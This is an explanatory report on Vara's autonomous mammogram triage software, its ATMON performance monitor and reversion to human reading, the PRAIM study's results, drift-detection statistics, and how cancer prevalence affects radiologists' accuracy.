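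The objection is right about the statistics, but car companies can also count less serious crashes, which happen far more often. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. They found significantly fewer crashes that caused injuries, after about a fifth of the distance that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for deaths. The researchers have an interest in the result, and the human estimates must allow for unreported minor crashes. But injury crashes are failures of the same general kind as fatal ones, so their number is some evidence of the danger. The early result in mammography is a count of successes, the cancers found, which gives only indirect information about the cancers missed.

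The more important difference is that people know about a crash when it happens. A company or regulator can stop the fleet the same day, even if investigators then argue for months about who caused the crash. No one can investigate a missed cancer until it is diagnosed.

In an invented example, a region screens 5,000 women a month, and a faulty software update doubles its interval cancers from 1.8 to 3.6 per 1,000. After six months the region has screened 30,000 women and missed 54 more cancers than usual. If these appeared at the pace of the Swiss cases, only about three of the 54 would have surfaced by then, along with about three that would have occurred anyway. Six interval cancers instead of three would look like ordinary fluctuation, and some of them wouldn't yet have reached the registry. To stop the software then, the region would need evidence other than the missed cancers.

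## Vara's mammogram triage and the return of a whole site to human reading

Vara, a Berlin company, makes software that clears screening mammograms without a radiologist. The company says it has built a monitor that can detect a fault in the software long before the missed cancers are discovered. If the monitor's measurements pass certain limits, it switches the whole screening site back to human reading, a step called reversion. This is the closest arrangement in diagnosis to a self-driving car's fallback.

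### What the certificate allows

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced a CE certificate under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation for what it calls autonomous triage. If the software classifies a mammogram as clearly normal, it may report it as normal without a radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist reads every other mammogram. The certificate covers organised screening, not women with symptoms, as Constantin reported in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026). It puts the product in Class IIb, which the trade news site MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. ChestLink is in the same class. An earlier certificate, which Vara (2025) announced in October 2025, let the software replace one of the two radiologists, so a human still read every mammogram.

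Vara says its monitor, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the mammography machines, daily performance signals, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If any of these leaves its limits, the company says, ATMON returns the site to full human reading. The announcement doesn't give the limits or say how long a signal must stay outside them, so outsiders can't judge how quickly a site would return to human reading.

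Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening* describes the monitor, ATMON, as "run by us" and says that its findings and decisions reach the site in review sessions. Vara therefore sets the limits for returning a whole site to human reading, a step that would stop its own product from working as sold. In automated driving, by contrast, UN rules set the minimum time for a handover.

Vara says that ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, writes of a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the process without approving each report. Oxipit's case study of ChestLink interpreted the Act more strictly, as requiring a physician to validate each result.

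A certificate lets Vara sell autonomous triage, but Muff wrote that screening programmes would not adopt it "tomorrow", and the company says that any rollout will follow national guidelines. In Germany, a binding guideline governs screening and two radiologists read each mammogram, so German sites would presumably need a rule change first. After the announcement, RT Medical, a medical imaging vendor, wrote that no peer-reviewed study had evaluated autonomous triage in live use.

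Constantin noticed that Vara's documents give different figures for its share of the German screening programme, with more than 50% in the press release and more than 60% in Muff's post. The discrepancy is minor, but the company's care with figures matters because much of the case for ATMON rests on its unpublished records.

### What PRAIM tested

The main published evidence for the software is PRAIM, a German study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Vara funded it, and its authors include Stefan Bunk, the company's chief technology officer. It covered 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

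The software scored every examination from 0 to 1. It tagged the lowest-scoring ones "normal" in the radiologists' worklist and left those with intermediate scores unlabeled. A radiologist first read the highest-scoring examinations, about 1.5% of the total, without help. If she found nothing suspicious, an alert that the researchers call a safety net marked the region that had produced the high score and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the suggestion.

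For each examination, each radiologist chose whether to use Vara's viewer or the site's usual software. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Examinations tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (adjusted) | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 (adjusted) | 37.4 | 38.3 |
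| Recalled women who had cancer (adjusted) | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Cancers found among examinations tagged normal | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). A good part of the increase came from the safety net. Radiologists saw its alert in 2,233 examinations and changed their minds in 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one in eight of all the cancers in the AI group.

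The table gives adjusted figures because of a serious problem with the comparison. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group received more of the suspicious images. The researchers hadn't expected this and had to change their analysis to give the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, judging by the pair of radiologists and the tag. Without the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a much smaller gap. A check with a pretend intervention found almost no effect, as it should have. A trial that assigned women at random, as MASAI did, wouldn't have needed this correction.

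### Cancers among the images tagged normal

Radiologists in PRAIM read every mammogram, including those tagged normal, so the study didn't test what Vara now sells. The researchers calculated that in a "fictitious" scenario where nobody read the mammograms tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls 15% lower, and the number of readings 56.7% lower. Vara calls this reduction in readings "a practical path forward" in *PRAIM*, a company post about the study.

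The calculation removes the cancers that radiologists found among the tagged examinations. There were only 45 in 262,055 examinations, or about one in 5,800, which is a good result. The calculation also leaves out cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, but this doesn't by itself favour the software, because double reading would have missed them too.

The count of 45 cancers may be too low, because the tag may have made radiologists less careful and led them to miss cancers that ordinary double reading would have found. The median reading time in the AI group was 16 seconds for a tagged examination and 30 seconds for one without a label. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged examinations when using Vara's viewer and 0.23 when using their usual software. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, and the radiologists chose which examinations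 to read in which viewer, so the gap is only weak evidence that the tag made them less careful.

The study was also published without a count of interval cancers. The researchers followed each woman for at least 200 days, long enough to document the cancers found at screening, and planned to look at later cancers after two to three years. The product went through ten updates during the study, three of which replaced the AI models.

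Part of PRAIM's good result has no bearing on autonomous clearing. The safety net finds cancers among the highest-scoring images, with a radiologist looking at each one. Clearing the lowest-scoring images saves work and spares some healthy women a recall, but it can't find a cancer.

Another trial came closer to testing autonomous clearing. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study of 31,301 women in which AI labelled 19,917 low-risk examinations as normal, leaving 36.4% for radiologists. The comparison strategy used 62,602 readings, two per woman, so the same women apparently had ordinary double reading as well. This design can show which cancers the software would have cleared while still protecting the women, but it can't show how a programme works without the second check.

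### Signals that arrive before the truth

No monitor can count missed cancers as they happen. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore separates detecting that the data have changed from detecting that the software has got worse. For both, it proposes a statistical test of whether cases from before and after deployment differ by more than chance would explain. A hospital can test for changed data using only the patients' characteristics and images, but testing for worse performance also requires the ground truth.

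The signals that a screening site could watch become available at very different times.

| Signal | When it is available | Its main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type, machine software and image quality | The same day | A change may not affect accuracy |
| Distribution of scores and share of images cleared | The same day | Gives no information on whether the cleared women are healthy |
| Recall rate | Within days | Also depends on the radiologists and on who attends |
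| Cancers found at screening | Weeks to months | Small numbers at any one site |
| Cancers among cleared women | Up to two years | Some never surface in that time |

The same-day signals are useful because the software's scores can vary greatly with the equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested a commercial program on Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. According to the University of St. Gallen, the data came from 22,673 examinations at six sites, and the distribution of scores differed between machines. Setting a separate threshold for each machine reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. In Britain, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI on 9,266 cases at 12 sites that did not affect the women's care. The data differed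 enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold. A site could detect this kind of mismatch from the scores alone.

A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, or 100 per working day. Suppose the software normally clears 59 of each day's 100 examinations, and a new machine raises this to 62. The change would not be noticeable on any single day, because chance alone moves the daily figure by up to ten either way. The usual remedy is a cumulative sum chart, which adds up the daily differences from the expected figure. After 20 working days the total would be about 60 extra clearances, whereas chance alone would typically move the total by about 22 in either direction.

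*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, applied such charts to several chest X-ray programs. Each finding had its own chart, with upper and lower limits on how often it was reported. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but warned that this might not account for every difference between patients. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes the same approach as borrowed from factories, where statistical limits separate ordinary variation from variation with a particular cause.

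An alarm from a chart doesn't identify what caused it. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI recalled about 95 in 1,000 women at their first screening but only about 26 in 1,000 at later ones. If the share of first-time participants rose from 17% to 25%, perhaps because a country had started inviting younger women, the recall rate would climb from about 37 to 43 per 1,000 even if the software didn't change. Muff cites the extension of screening ages in Europe as one reason performance may drift.

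A more dangerous fault would trigger no alarm. Suppose 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, and the software normally clears three of them but clears nine after a faulty update. The share of images cleared rises by only 0.06 percentage points, and the recall rate barely changes. The number of cancers found falls from 57 to 51 per 10,000, or from 11.4 to 10.2 a month at the typical site. With the error limits used in MASAI's sample size calculation, the site would need about five years to detect the fall.

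Vara could detect a shared fault faster by pooling results across sites. The company reports more than 250,000 screenings a month on its platform, equal to about 125 such sites. If all of them used autonomous triage and had the same fault, it would show up in the pooled results after about two weeks of screening, plus the time needed for diagnosis. Pooling would not help with a local fault, such as a bad interaction with one site's machine.

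Randomly checking cleared images, as Nash and colleagues recommend for chest X-rays, would also be slow to reveal the fault. If radiologists at the typical site reread a tenth of the cleared mammograms and caught every cancer in them, they would find about two cancers per year after the faulty update, compared with fewer than one per year before it.

Vara also says that ATMON "tunes thresholds", which could hide a problem. If too many images are cleared, the monitor might adjust the threshold until the share returns to 59%. The signal would be back within its limits, but nobody would know whether the software was as accurate as before. Similarly, a machine that keeps a bleeding patient's blood pressure steady can hide the bleeding. The risk depends largely on whether a person investigates the cause before the threshold changes, which Vara's announcement doesn't cover.

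### The images left for radiologists

Even when the software works as intended, it changes the radiologists' task. Suppose it clears 59.4% of the same 10,000 mammograms, the share in PRAIM's AI group, including three of the 60 with cancer. The radiologists then read the remaining 4,060, of which 57 show cancer. The prevalence of cancer among the mammograms they read rises from 6 to 14 per 1,000.

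Three lost cancers is a cautious assumption, since an estimate based on PRAIM's figures would be about one. The rise in prevalence hardly depends on this number. In PRAIM, there were 14.2 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations without a normal tag. Radiologists recalled 8.1% of the women without a normal tag, compared with 1.2% of those with one.

People are worse at finding things that are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this effect on real mammograms in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 50 examinations with cancer and 50 without into an urban hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a separate session, where half of the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers during normal work than in the session.

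*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports a laboratory experiment in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in 50% of the images, 16% when it appeared in 10%, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. The paper also mentions earlier studies in which doctors were more likely to miss wrist fractures and blood clots in the lungs when these were less common.

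Part of the explanation may be that people get into the habit of answering no. If so, raising the prevalence should produce more false alarms as well as more cancers found. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested this by adding fake targets to a simulated breast screening task. Participants found more of the real targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, which the researchers considered far too high for a screening programme. Participants had become more willing to report a target, but no better at telling targets from normal images.

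The laboratory figures cover a much wider range of prevalence than the change at a screening site. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that targets appear in half of the images in a standard search experiment, while breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women. In the experiment, lowering prevalence from 10% to 1% raised the share of missed targets by 14 percentage points. As a rough extrapolation, if the trend continued below 1%, raising prevalence from 6 to 14 per 1,000 would cut the share of missed cancers by about five percentage points. That is roughly three of the 57 cancers, enough to offset the three the software cleared.

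This is a plausible benefit of triage, but the estimate extrapolates a long way from a simple laboratory task. It also assumes that as many radiologists read each remaining image as before. The certificate requires only one, and a programme that moved from two readers to one for the suspicious images could lose more cancer detections than it gained from the higher prevalence.

### Reversion compared with a handover

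Muff compares autonomous triage with an autopilot that handles the long, stable stretches of a flight. In this comparison, ATMON signals when radiologists should "take back control", as pilots do for take-off, landing and critical situations. Returning a site to human reading also resembles a Level 3 car's handover to its driver, but the two differ in what triggers them and whom they protect.

A car prompts its driver to take over because of something happening on that trip. ATMON would return a whole site to human reading because of a pattern across many completed examinations. The radiologist would then read the next day's images from the beginning, rather than take over a task already under way. The nearest equivalent on the road would be a carmaker disabling Level 3 on one stretch of motorway after a bad month there, which would protect later drivers.

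A woman whose mammogram the software cleared the week before the site returned to human reading keeps her normal report unless someone rereads her images. At the site with the new machine, the software would have cleared about 1,240 women during the 20 working days the chart needed. Unlike a past driving situation, their images are still available for review. At PRAIM's average of 39 seconds for a tagged examination, one radiologist could reread them all in about 13 hours. Even after a fault that ran for a year, rereading would take about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work.

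Vara's announcement and Muff's post describe the switch to human reading but don't mention rereading earlier images. A screening programme could require this rereading as a condition of using the software. It would need a rule for how far back to go, because a trend has no clear starting point. A sensible minimum would be to go back to the last change of machine or software version.

Returning a site to human reading also requires enough radiologists to resume reading every mammogram at short notice. In the example, they would go from reading 4,060 mammograms to 10,000. Normal images are quicker to read, so reading time would rise by less, about 85% at PRAIM's average speeds, if two radiologists read each image before and after the change. If the site had moved to one reader for the remaining images and then went back to two for all of them, reading time would nearly quadruple. Programmes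 that adopt triage because they are short of radiologists are the least likely to have radiologists to spare. Mammograms can wait, but a long queue delays diagnosis for women who have cancer.

On the day a site returned to human reading, cancer prevalence in the radiologists' worklist would drop from 14 back to 6 per 1,000. If the experiments are a guide, the radiologists would then miss a larger share of the cancers they see, while reading more than twice as many images. This is another reason to leave some normal images on their lists even while the software is working well.
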